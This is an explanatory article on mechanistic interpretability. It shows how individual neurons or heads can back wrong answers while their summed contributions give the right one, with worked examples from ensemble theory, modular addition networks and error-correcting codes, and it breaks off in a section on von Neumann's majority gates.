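# Auditing neural networks whose parts are wrong but whose sum is right

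## How a sum can be right when its parts are wrong

A neural network is a large arithmetic expression whose constants, the weights, come from training on examples. Nobody can tell by looking at the weights what procedure the network follows. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers usually take the network apart, work out what each part does, and combine the descriptions.

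Some networks compute their output as a sum, which can be right even when no part gives the right answer or many parts favour a wrong one. Someone who inspects such a network part by part to decide whether to trust its answers can describe every part correctly and still misjudge the whole. The opposite mistake is also possible, because every part can look nearly right on its own while a small error common to all of them remains in the total.

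### Parts that add

The neuron is the smallest part that researchers usually examine. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Ideally each neuron would represent one feature, such as a curve in an image, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give superposition as the leading explanation. In superposition, the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as directions that are nearly at right angles, so the features interfere with each other somewhat. A "unit" can therefore be any part that someone examines on its own, whether a neuron, a direction or an attention head.

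Attention heads are parts of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. An attention head moves information between tokens. It gives each earlier token a share of attention, mixes their vectors in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the current token's vector. The attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which are made of ordinary neurons and work on one token at a time.

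Much of the field's vocabulary for this comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper showed that the heads in a layer work independently and that each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. This stream is the token's initial vector plus the output of every layer so far, and it computes nothing itself. Later units read from it and add to it, and whatever one unit has written stays there until another writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads remove earlier layers' output in this way.

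The model turns its final vector into one score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Since the final vector is a sum, and each logit is (apart from a rescaling) a weighted sum of that vector's entries, every logit can be split into contributions. A contribution is the signed amount that one unit adds to one logit on one input.

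*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) adds up the contributions of the parts of a real model, Qwen3-4B. Each prompt lists a dozen sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after each pleasant one and "bar" after each complaint, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. The answer's margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. The average margin was 0.68 nats. The attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 and those in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, while the late MLP layers subtracted 0.11. The sum of all the contributions matched the model's actual margin to within 0.045 nats on average. No single head contributed more than 0.2 nats, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 nats needs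 at least seven heads.

### Reading a unit and removing it

Reading off contributions this way is called direct logit attribution. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes it as projecting each component's output onto the direction that raises the target token's logit. It takes little compute and leaves the network unchanged, but it credits whichever unit wrote last. Qwen's layers 21 to 29 contain "reader" heads, which look up the labels of similar sentences in the prompt. Most of what these heads write reaches the answer through later units, so their direct contributions understate their effect. All the heads in those layers together directly contributed only 0.14 nats, but when Gao and Gao knocked out twenty readers, the margin fell by 0.74 nats. Knocking out twenty random heads from the same layers moved it by 0.02.

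Ablating a unit, or knocking it out, means replacing its activation with another value and watching what changes. The three common replacements are zero, the unit's average over some set of inputs (mean ablation), and the value the unit took on a different input (resample ablation). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. If a unit's activation stays near 7 for every input, later layers may depend on that 7, in which case setting it to zero disrupts them in a way that has little to do with the information the unit carries. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what varies, although the average may be a value the unit never takes. Resampling guarantees a realistic value but brings in information from another input.

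The choice of ablation method can change the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit extracted from one band of inputs works better on that band than on others. Under resample ablation, it worked slightly better on its own band in every model. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it vanished, with circuits in two models working worse on their own band. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scored how well ablating one head at a time identifies backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation.

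A circuit is a subset of units and connections that supposedly carries out one task. To check one, researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything else and see how much of the behaviour is left. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes the resulting score, faithfulness, as a ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing kept) / (full model − nothing kept)

In Gao and Gao's tests on prompts with symbols as labels, a circuit of 79 heads scored 0.28 nats below the intact model, while keeping no heads scored 0.69 below. The circuit therefore closed about 59% of the gap, (0.69 − 0.28) / 0.69. Those runs replaced the missing heads' values with values from closely matched prompts. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, they pushed the late layers so far from their normal range that the test could no longer distinguish a good circuit from an empty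 one. On rare-word labels, a slightly smaller version of the circuit reduced the margin from 1.13 to −0.79 nats, close to the results for a random set of heads (−0.83) and no heads (−0.82).

The score can also exceed 1. When Gao and Gao enlarged the circuit to 189 heads, it did better alone than the full model, because many of the late heads left out worked, on balance, against the right answer.

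### Three senses of "wrong"

People who call a unit wrong can mean quite different things by it. Suppose a network has three possible answers and two units, with these contributions to the logits:

| | Right answer | Rival 1 | Rival 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Unit B | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 4 |

On this input, each of the two units gives a wrong top answer, but their sum gives the right one by a clear margin. Neurons in small networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) behave somewhat like this. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes their signals as noisy and biased, and accurate only in combination.

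A unit can also be wrong by pushing the output away from the right answer, but whether it does so can depend on which rival answer is used for comparison. Unit A moves the output towards the right answer relative to rival 2 (3 against 0) and away from it relative to rival 1 (3 against 4). This ambiguity disappears when there are only two candidates. Gao and Gao found two dozen heads that push the output away from whichever label came last in the prompt, and removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats. By that measure the heads do harm, but without them the model favours the most recent label whether or not it is correct.

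The third kind of wrong unit contributes information that is true but too coarse to determine the answer. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on a simplified version of indirect object identification. In a sentence such as "John and Mary came in, and John handed the keys to", the right continuation is the name that has appeared only once. Adhikari's version drops the grammar and keeps the names, of which there are six. A network with one layer and one attention head never solved this task. It learned to narrow the six names down to the two in the prompt, and never ranked any other name first, but it gave each of the two a probability of about one half.

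The distinction matters in practice because the tools detect different things. Direct logit attribution immediately exposes a false top answer, but it shows a coarse unit as a tie, which is easy to dismiss as no signal. Ablation can show that the behaviour depends on a unit but reveals little about why. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that what information a unit carries, whether the behaviour depends on it, and what job it does are separate findings that each need their own evidence.

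### Four ways to be right together

When Adhikari added a second head to the one-layer network, accuracy reached 100%. The first head writes roughly the sum of the two names' directions, and the second writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one. In round numbers, the first head adds 1 to both Mary and John, and the second adds 1 to Mary and subtracts 1 from John. Mary ends on 2 and John on 0, because the two contributions to John cancel. This is perhaps the smallest network that anyone has taken apart to show cancellation. The real heads are less tidy (the second also writes a little of the sum), but the right answer doesn't depend on exact cancellation. Even at half strength, the second head would leave Mary ahead by 1.5 to 0.5.

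The sum of units A and B in the table works as a vote. Their errors fall on different wrong answers while their support for the right answer adds up, so no error has to be subtracted. *Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-network Ensemble* recounts the classic result, from Hansen and Salamon in 1990, that if networks err less than half the time on an input, and err independently, a large enough group of them will almost never be wrong. If voters are each wrong 30% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of three is wrong 21.6% of the time, and a majority vote of twenty-five is wrong less than 2% of the time. If all twenty-five make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time. *Generating Accurate and Diverse Members* adds that Hansen and Salamon's assumptions rarely hold in practice.

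A group can also encode its answer as a pattern, with each unit supplying one digit. A later stage then compares the whole pattern with those that stand for possible answers and finds the closest match. If the valid patterns differ from one another in enough places, a pattern with one wrong digit is still closest to the correct one. It may make no sense to ask which answer a single digit favours, just as it would make no sense to ask whose number is indicated by the third digit of a telephone number.

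Unlike the other three, compensation appears only after damage. When someone removes a unit, other units contribute more than before, and the output barely changes. Hu and colleagues mention this self-repair as a reason the effect of an ablation reflects both the unit removed and the response of the rest of the network. An auditor who sees no change after removing a unit therefore can't conclude that it was idle.

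Real networks mix these mechanisms. For instance, He and colleagues describe modular addition as a majority vote in which the balanced arrangement of the neurons cancels the noise.

### What the size of the errors leaves out

*Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1995) shows exactly how much averaging numerical estimates improves on the individual estimates. The paper deals with ensembles, which average the outputs of several complete networks, but the algebra applies to any set of estimates of one quantity.

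Let t be the true value, v one member's estimate and V the average of all the estimates. A member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's own error:

v − t = (v − V) + (V − t)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term drops out, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging gives

(V − t)² = average of (v − t)² − average of (v − V)²

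The squared error of the average output equals the members' average squared error minus the average squared distance of their outputs from that average. Krogh and Vedelsby call this last term the ambiguity. They allow unequal weights, as long as the weights are positive and sum to one.

Suppose the true value is 10 and three members estimate 16, 9 and 5. All three are wrong, and their squared errors of 36, 1 and 25 average 20.67. The mean of their estimates is 10, so the group's error is zero and the spread around the mean is also 20.67.

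If the estimates stay the same but the true value is 9, the members' average squared error becomes 21.67, the spread is still 20.67, and the group's squared error is 1. One member was exactly right this time, so the average was less accurate than that member's estimate. The identity guarantees that the group's squared error is no larger than the members' average squared error, but not that the group does as well as its best member.

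The spread came out the same in both cases because it does not involve the true value. As Krogh and Vedelsby stress, one can therefore measure it on inputs whose correct answer is unknown. The members' average squared error can never be smaller than their spread, so wide disagreement proves that some members are far off. Agreement proves much less, since a million identical networks, in Krogh and Vedelsby's example, hold no more information than one.

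Making networks disagree more can also make each one less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples and withheld different examples from each so that they would disagree. With 40 examples withheld per network, the ensemble's error was the same as with none withheld, because the extra disagreement only made up for the networks' larger individual errors.

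A network adds its units' contributions instead of averaging them, but a sum and an average differ only in scale. If N units contribute to a margin, we can treat N times each unit's contribution as an estimate of the margin, and the average of these estimates is the actual margin. This interpretation is reasonable for a hundred neurons that do the same sort of work, but strained for Adhikari's two heads, which do different jobs.

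The identity describes one input at a time. Over many inputs, what counts is whether the units' errors rise and fall together. Suppose that N errors average out to zero over the inputs, that each has variance s², and that each pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of rs² each, divided by N², which simplifies to

s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

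*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) gives the same formula, following Hastie and colleagues, to explain why the decision trees in a forest need to differ. Only the second term shrinks as N grows. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon work through the case of two errors, where the variance of the average is s²(1 + r)/2. This is half of s² if the errors are independent and more than half if they are positively correlated. At r = −1, the errors cancel completely.

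For a hundred units the formula and the identity together give the following, in multiples of s²:

| Correlation r | Average squared error of one unit | Spread around the average | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/99 (about −0.01) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Inspecting single units can give only the second column, which is the same in every row. Going from no correlation to a correlation of 0.1 makes the group's error eleven times larger, so a hundred units are together about as accurate as nine independent ones. The spread falls only from 0.99 to 0.891. At the top of the table, the errors cancel perfectly with pairwise correlations of about −0.01, which anyone checking the units in pairs would probably round to zero.

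Correlations of around 0.1 are not unusual in brains. Farbodkia, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *How noise correlations impact the amount of information in superior colliculus*, recorded pairs of neurons in a region of the monkey midbrain during a visual search task. Where both neurons responded to the same part of the visual field, their noise had an average correlation of 0.14. By the formula, no number of such neurons could do better than about seven independent ones. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* describes an old puzzle that this limit may explain. Single neurons often detect a faint stimulus about as well as the whole animal does, even though pooling many of them should make the animal far better.

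To know whether a network's errors will cancel, an auditor therefore has to measure them together on the same inputs, and look at the total error as well as at pairs of errors. Even then, the result may not hold for other inputs. The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero, which fails if an unfamiliar kind of input shifts every unit the same way. Averaging does not reduce a shared shift, however many units there are.

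## Modular addition: neurons that each back the wrong number

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers can write an equation for what every neuron in a trained network contributes to the answer. The task is to add two whole numbers x and y and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, written (x + y) mod p. Clock arithmetic is the case p = 12, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. With p = 23, adding 15 and 12 gives 4. The network computes one logit for each of the p possible answers and picks the answer with the highest logit.

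### The trained network

He and colleagues trained a network with a single layer of 512 neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers from 0 to 22. Each neuron has one input weight for every number, and for a pair (x, y) it adds the weights for x and y. It passes this total through ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. It then multiplies the result by 23 output weights, one for each possible answer, and adds the products to the logits.

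After training, a neuron's input weights, plotted against the numbers 0 to 22, trace an almost perfect cosine wave, and so do its output weights. Both waves have the same frequency k, which is the number of full cycles they complete over the 23 numbers. With ω = 360° × k/p, and leaving out the heights of the waves, the weights are

input weight for number j = cos(ωj + φ)

output weight for answer j = cos(ωj + ψ)

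The angles φ and ψ are the phases, which set where each wave starts in its cycle. In every neuron, the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase (ψ ≈ 2φ). Together, the neurons use all 11 frequencies that are distinguishable on 23 numbers, and the phases at each frequency are spread evenly around the circle. The waves have about the same amplitude in every neuron, so no neuron dominates.

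*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for a generalised version of the task. He et al. explain the pattern by a competition between frequencies inside each neuron during training. The frequency that starts out large, with its two phases already close to the doubling relation, grows faster than the others and comes to dominate. This explanation doesn't extend to every network, since *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single-neuron network need not settle on one frequency.

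### What one neuron contributes

The algebra is simpler if the neuron squares its total instead of applying ReLU, and a test described below shows that the trained network works equally well that way. The total for a pair is

cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) = 2 cos(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)

Squaring this, and using the identity 2cos²(A/2) = 1 + cos A, turns it into the first two factors of the expression below. The third factor is the output weight. Up to a constant, the neuron's contribution to the logit of answer j is

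cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · 2(1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)) · cos(ωj + 2φ)

Only the last factor contains j, and the first two are never negative, so the neuron ranks the answers in the same order for every input. We say that a neuron backs the number whose logit it raises most. Each neuron always backs the same number, the j for which ωj is closest to −2φ. For example, a neuron that backs 4 does so even when the sum is 17. The input changes only how strongly the neuron backs its number, and in the rare case where that strength is exactly zero, the neuron backs nothing.

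The phases are spread evenly, so roughly the same number of neurons back each of the 23 numbers. For any pair of inputs, about 22 of the 512 neurons back the right answer and about 490 back a wrong one.

The network still gets the right answer because of the middle factor, cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ), which is the value of the neuron's own output wave at the right answer. A neuron therefore contributes most when the right answer is high on its fixed wave, and almost nothing when the right answer is at the bottom. This depends on the doubled phase, because with any other output phase a neuron's strength would no longer match how well its output wave suits the input.

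### Three neurons and three wrong numbers

A network small enough to check by hand has p = 5, one frequency (k = 1, so ω = 72°) and three neurons, with phases of 40°, 100° and 160°. Let x = 1 and y = 2, so the right answer is 3. The first factor, cos²(36°) ≈ 0.65, is the same for all three neurons, so the table omits it. The strength is the middle factor.

| Neuron | Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
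|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 40° | 2.88 | 0.50 | −2.54 | −2.07 | 1.26 | **2.85** |
| φ = 100° | 3.12 | −2.93 | 0.11 | **3.00** | 1.74 | −1.92 |
| φ = 160° | 0.005 | 0.00 | **0.00** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | −2.43 | −2.43 | 0.93 | **3.00** | 0.93 |

The neurons give their highest scores to 4, 2 and 1, although the margin for 1 is too small to show. None of them scores 3 highest, yet 3 clearly has the highest total. The totals in the bottom row are exactly 3cos(72°(3 − j)), a wave that peaks at the right answer.

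Someone simplifying this network might remove the 100° neuron because it backs 2, which is wrong. The network would then answer 4, because the neuron also adds 1.74 to the right answer's score and subtracts 1.92 from the score for 4. Its support for 2 is harmless because the 40° neuron cancels most of it. Removing the 40° neuron instead would also produce a wrong answer, 2.

Removing the 160° neuron changes nothing visible on this input, so an ablation test run on that input alone would make the neuron look idle. But its strength is 3.70 for pairs that add up to 1, and the network gets those pairs wrong without it.

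The name "majority vote" fits this mechanism only loosely, because counting which numbers the neurons promote would not reveal the sum. If all three neurons contributed with equal strength, their waves would cancel and every logit would be zero, whatever the input. All the information about the sum is in the strengths. A list of what each neuron promotes therefore describes the network's output weights correctly but does not show how the network adds.

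### Which errors cancel and which do not

Multiplying out the last two factors shows where the right answer comes from. Apart from the common factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2), a neuron contributes

cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)

The first term peaks at the right answer and does not depend on the phase, so it is identical in every neuron of the same frequency. The other two terms are noise, and their mean square over phases and answers is five times that of the first term, which is why single neurons look so unreliable.

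The noise vanishes from the sum if the doubled phases and the quadrupled phases each balance around the circle. This requires at least three neurons. With two neurons 90° apart in phase, the doubled phases balance, but the quadrupled phases coincide and add up. The phases 40°, 100° and 160° satisfy both conditions exactly, and the trained network, with about 46 neurons per frequency, nearly satisfies them.

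The common factor is a different kind of error. It doesn't depend on the phase, so no arrangement of phases can remove it. Multiplied by the signal, it gives

½cos(ω(x + y − j)) + ¼cos(ω(2x − j)) + ¼cos(ω(2y − j))

The group therefore supports two wrong answers as well, 2x and 2y, at half the strength of the right one. Adding up all the frequencies sharpens each of these three waves into a spike, because waves of every frequency agree at their shared peak and nearly cancel elsewhere. He and colleagues prove that in an idealised network, with N neurons at each frequency, perfectly balanced phases and the same scale a for every neuron,

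logit of j = (aN/2) · (−1 + (p/2)[j = x + y] + (p/4)[j = 2x] + (p/4)[j = 2y])

where a square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds (mod p) and 0 otherwise. Take p = 23, x = 3 and y = 10. In units of aN/2, the right answer 13 gets 10.5, the false peaks at 6 and 20 get 4.75 each, and every other number gets −1. More neurons make all three peaks taller without changing their proportions. If x equals y, the false peaks land on the right answer and reinforce it.

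The false peaks don't cause errors because the network's answer is the number with the highest logit. The right answer's logit exceeds theirs by aNp/8, and this gap grows with the weights during training. Once the gap reaches 8, the 22 wrong answers together receive less than 1% of the probability.

To see how much the balance matters, He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons with the same scale and all 11 frequencies, but confined the phases to part of the circle. They measured the loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). Guessing evenly among 23 numbers would give a loss of 3.14. The middle column below is calculated from the formula above. If each doubled phase is an arrow of length 1, the column shows the length of the average arrow, which is zero when the phases balance.

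| Phases spread evenly over | Imbalance of doubled phases | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 72° | 0.76 | 4.82 |
| 0° to 144° | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| 0° to 216° | 0.16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0° to 288° | 0.19 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0° to 360° | 0 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A wider spread isn't always better, since the network with a 216° spread does better than the one with 288°. Ranking the five networks by imbalance gives the same order as ranking them by loss. The worst network does worse than guessing, but its neurons, like those of the best, each have a clean wave and a correctly doubled phase, so an auditor who checked the neurons one at a time would pass both networks.

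Using more frequencies also lowered the average loss. With the same 128 neurons and evenly spread phases, it fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight.

### Swapping the activation function

The trained network uses ReLU, so the squared version needs some justification. He et al. replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without changing its weights. The network still answered every pair correctly with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ and eˣ. Its accuracy fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, compared with 4.3% for random guessing.

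The symmetry of these functions explains why. Any function splits into an even part, which gives the same output for a total and its negative, and an odd part, which changes sign when the total does. ReLU, for example, has the odd part x/2 and the even part |x|/2. Every term that the odd part adds to a neuron's contribution contains an odd multiple of the phase, so evenly spread phases cancel all of these terms, including any that depend on the sum. The even part produces terms in which the doubled output phase cancels the phase completely, so these terms survive and carry the answer.

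Replacing ReLU with |x| changes what single neurons do far more than it changes the network's output, and the network's answers stay the same. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its total is negative, but with |x| it responds to those inputs as well, so a description of which inputs activate it would have to be rewritten.

The proof still covers an idealised case. He and colleagues found that, with ReLU, a neuron's waves pick up faint extra components at multiples of its main frequency. They calculated that the push training gives them shrinks roughly with the square of the multiple, so the components stay small in this network. Extra components do matter in another network, discussed below.

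### Clocks and pizzas

Earlier work on modular addition mostly studied small transformers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one with p = 113 on 30% of the pairs until it could also add the rest. A sum of five waves of the form cos(ω(x + y − j)), each with a different frequency ω, explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Erasing those five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and erasing all the others slightly improved it.

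In this description, each part is a frequency rather than a neuron, and it gives the right answer by only a small margin. A single wave over 113 numbers peaks at the correct sum, but it is 99.8% as high at the runner-up. Different frequencies have different runners-up, so adding the waves widens the correct sum's lead. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons produce these waves but did not explain how.

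Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock. The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds the two angles. They also described an alternative, the pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint's direction from the centre gives the sum, because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Finding the midpoint takes only addition, whereas adding angles requires the network to multiply its inputs.

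The pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is the centre itself, which has no direction. In the logits, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

clock: cos(ω(x + y − j))

pizza: |cos(ω(x − y)/2)| · cos(ω(x + y − j))

The extra factor is the square root of the common factor in the squared neurons above, so the three-neuron network has the same weakness. On its circle of five numbers, 0 and 2 are as far apart as possible, and the right answer for that pair leads by only 0.20, compared with 1.36 for 1 and 2. Adding three neurons at the only other frequency, where 0 and 2 are neighbours, raises the lead to 1.88 for both pairs.

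Zhong and colleagues found that the circles in a trained network with p = 59 compensated for each other's errors. When they kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of pairs right and failed completely at certain differences between x and y. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with six it got all of them right. They describe this as error correction by running several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel. Three of the six circles were partners of the other three, arranged so that numbers opposite each other on the main circle were close together on its partner. The partners scored only 16.7% on their own.

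Researchers now disagree about whether the clock exists in trained networks. Zhong and colleagues found it in transformers with ordinary attention, and found the pizza in transformers whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. One of their measures runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the right answer's logit depends on the difference between x and y. A typical pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical clock network scored 0.85.

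Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disagree. They treated all the neurons of one frequency as a single object and examined the shape traced by those neurons' inputs over all pairs of numbers. In both kinds of transformer that Zhong and colleagues had compared, including trained models they had released, the shape was the flat disc of a pizza. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. After analysing 703 trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

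The two groups measured different stages of the computation. The disc describes what enters the neurons, and Zhong and colleagues' measurement describes the output logits, so a network can have both pizza-shaped inputs and clock-like logits.

### One rectangle per neuron

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, had already found such a network and worked out how its neurons produce the waves. The network is a transformer with uniform attention, 512 neurons, four main frequencies and p = 59. Its neurons resemble those of He and colleagues in that each has one main frequency and an output phase twice its input phase.

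Suppose that a frequency had infinitely many neurons, one for every possible phase. Their sum would be an integral over the phase, which has an exact solution. Leaving out the factor that depends on x − y, it is

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωj + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(x + y − j))

with φ running once around the circle. The right-hand side is the wave that peaks at the correct sum. A real layer has only a hundred or so neurons per frequency, so it approximates the area under the curve with a row of rectangles, one for each neuron. The neuron's phase determines where its rectangle stands and how tall it is, and the size of its weights determines the width. A single rectangle can lie above or below the axis and reveals little about the total area.

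Yip and colleagues compared the sum of rectangles with the exact integral for every input and answer. The average error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. (The error limits that they could prove without trying every input were far looser.)

The even spread of the phases can't by itself explain this accuracy. At one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Random phases would give gaps with a standard deviation about equal to their average, so these phases are only slightly more evenly spaced than random ones. A rough calculation suggests that 116 equally weighted neurons with random phases would miss the integral by around a quarter, and the network has about that many neurons at this frequency. The widths of the rectangles, or the order of wide and narrow gaps, must remove most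 of that error. Yip and colleagues note that too much coverage in one region partly cancels too little in the next, but they had no efficient way to calculate how much.

The result holds for most retrained networks, though some parts replicate better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random starting weights and training pairs. In 100 of these, the main input and output frequencies matched in every neuron. Among those 100, the doubled phase held closely at all main frequencies in 78, but the phases met the test for an even spread in only 54. Even so, all measured approximation errors were below 10% in 82% of the 358 combinations of network and frequency. Even spacing seems to be one way to make the errors cancel, and perhaps not the usual one.

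### A correction that sometimes pushes the wrong way

The integral describes a pizza, so the pizza formula ought to fit the network's logits best. It explained 86% of their variance, while the clock formula explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a faint second wave in the neurons' input weights, usually at twice the main frequency. It contributes

−cos(ω(x − y)) · cos(ω(x + y − j))

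with some constant in front. When x and y are opposite each other, −cos(ω(x − y)) is +1, and the second wave supports the right answer just where the main wave gives out. When x equals y it is −1, and the second wave pushes against the right answer. The main wave is then at its strongest and can afford the loss. Apart from the constant, this is the formula that Zhong and colleagues gave for their partner circles.

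The sum of the two contributions varies less than either one. On its own, the main wave's factor ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the pair. If the second wave is 0.42 times as strong as the main one, the combined factor stays between about 0.42 and 0.72. A nearly constant factor distinguishes a clock from a pizza in the logits, so the sum of the two flawed contributions resembles the clock algorithm, even though neither contribution carries it out.

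There is good evidence for this account. Yip and colleagues looked at the logits that come from the |x| half of ReLU alone. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in these logits, and the clock formula explained 85%. The correction must therefore come through the other half, plain x, as their integral for the second wave also implies. In the 151 networks, about 84% of neurons had their second-largest wave at twice the main frequency.

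This suggests a limit on the activation-swap test. The network of He and colleagues performed just as well when |x| replaced ReLU, because it has all 11 frequencies and each makes up for pairs that others handle weakly. The same swap should remove the correction from Yip and colleagues' network, which has only four main frequencies.

### Backing one number or narrowing down to several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sort of neuron without mentioning voting. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only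 one number below 91 belongs to both sets.

This doesn't work directly for a prime such as 23 or 59, which can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version. Each neuron has a frequency that sets the order of the numbers around a circle, and the neuron responds to, and supports, a block of neighbours on that circle. McCracken and colleagues call this block an approximate coset. Blocks from different neurons overlap in different places, and the right answer is the number that enough of them contain.

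The three-neuron example fits this description. The 40° neuron raises the logits of 3, 4 and 0, and the 100° neuron raises those of 1, 2 and 3. Only 3 is in both blocks. The 160° neuron raises the logits of 0 and 1, neither of which is the answer, but by almost nothing.

The two accounts agree on what a neuron computes but emphasise different properties of it. In McCracken and colleagues' equations, a neuron whose input weights peak at one number for x and another for y has output weights that peak at the sum of those two numbers. If both inputs share the same weights, as in He and colleagues' network, this is the doubled phase in different notation. The number at the neuron's output peak is usually wrong, but the block of numbers it supports usually contains the right answer when the neuron is strongly active. Whether the neuron counts as mistaken or merely vague depends on whether it is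 judged by the peak of its wave or by the whole upper half.

"Usually" is needed because a weakly active neuron can support a block that excludes the answer, as the 160° neuron does. McCracken and colleagues state a theorem that first-layer neurons activate on an approximate coset containing the right answer, but their definition lets the block be as wide as necessary. They acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-shaped response would satisfy it, so the theorem is weak evidence that networks intersect sets. Their measurements are more informative, showing that replacing the first layer's neurons with ideal waves usually left accuracy intact across many architectures and training settings.

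Their work also helps explain why the networks in this section use such different numbers of frequencies. Networks with one layer of neurons and a fixed code for each number learn every possible frequency, which meant all 11 in the work of He and colleagues. Networks that learn their own representation of the numbers, or have more layers, use only a handful, such as the five out of a possible 56 that Nanda and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues prove that randomly chosen frequencies separate the right answer from the others with high probability once the number of frequencies grows in proportion to the logarithm of p. They don't know why training switches from one solution to the other.

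The accounts do differ on the size of the lead. The logarithmic result assumes that every frequency contributes a pure clock wave, with no factor that depends on x − y, so there are no weak pairs and no false peaks at 2x and 2y. A pizza network with few frequencies has weak pairs and fewer other frequencies to make up for them, so its lead is smaller than the theorem implies unless something like Yip and colleagues' second wave compensates.

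## Error-correcting codes in circuits, brains and networks

The modular addition network works because training balances its neurons' errors against one another. Engineers who need right answers from unreliable parts usually use an error-correcting code instead. A code uses more symbols than the message needs, so only a few of the possible patterns are valid, and a decoder replaces any invalid pattern with the closest valid one.

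The simplest code writes every bit three times. Only 000 and 111 are legal, so the decoder turns 010 into 0. It turns 110 into 1, which is a mistake if the original was 000. In general, if all legal patterns differ from each other in at least d places, the decoder can repair (d − 1)/2 wrong symbols, rounded down. Here d is 3, so it can repair one.

### Majority gates that can fail

The parts of a decoder can also fail. John von Neumann worked out how much this matters in *Probabilistic Logics*, his 1952 lectures, published in 1956. His basic part is the majority gate, which takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value that at least two of them share.

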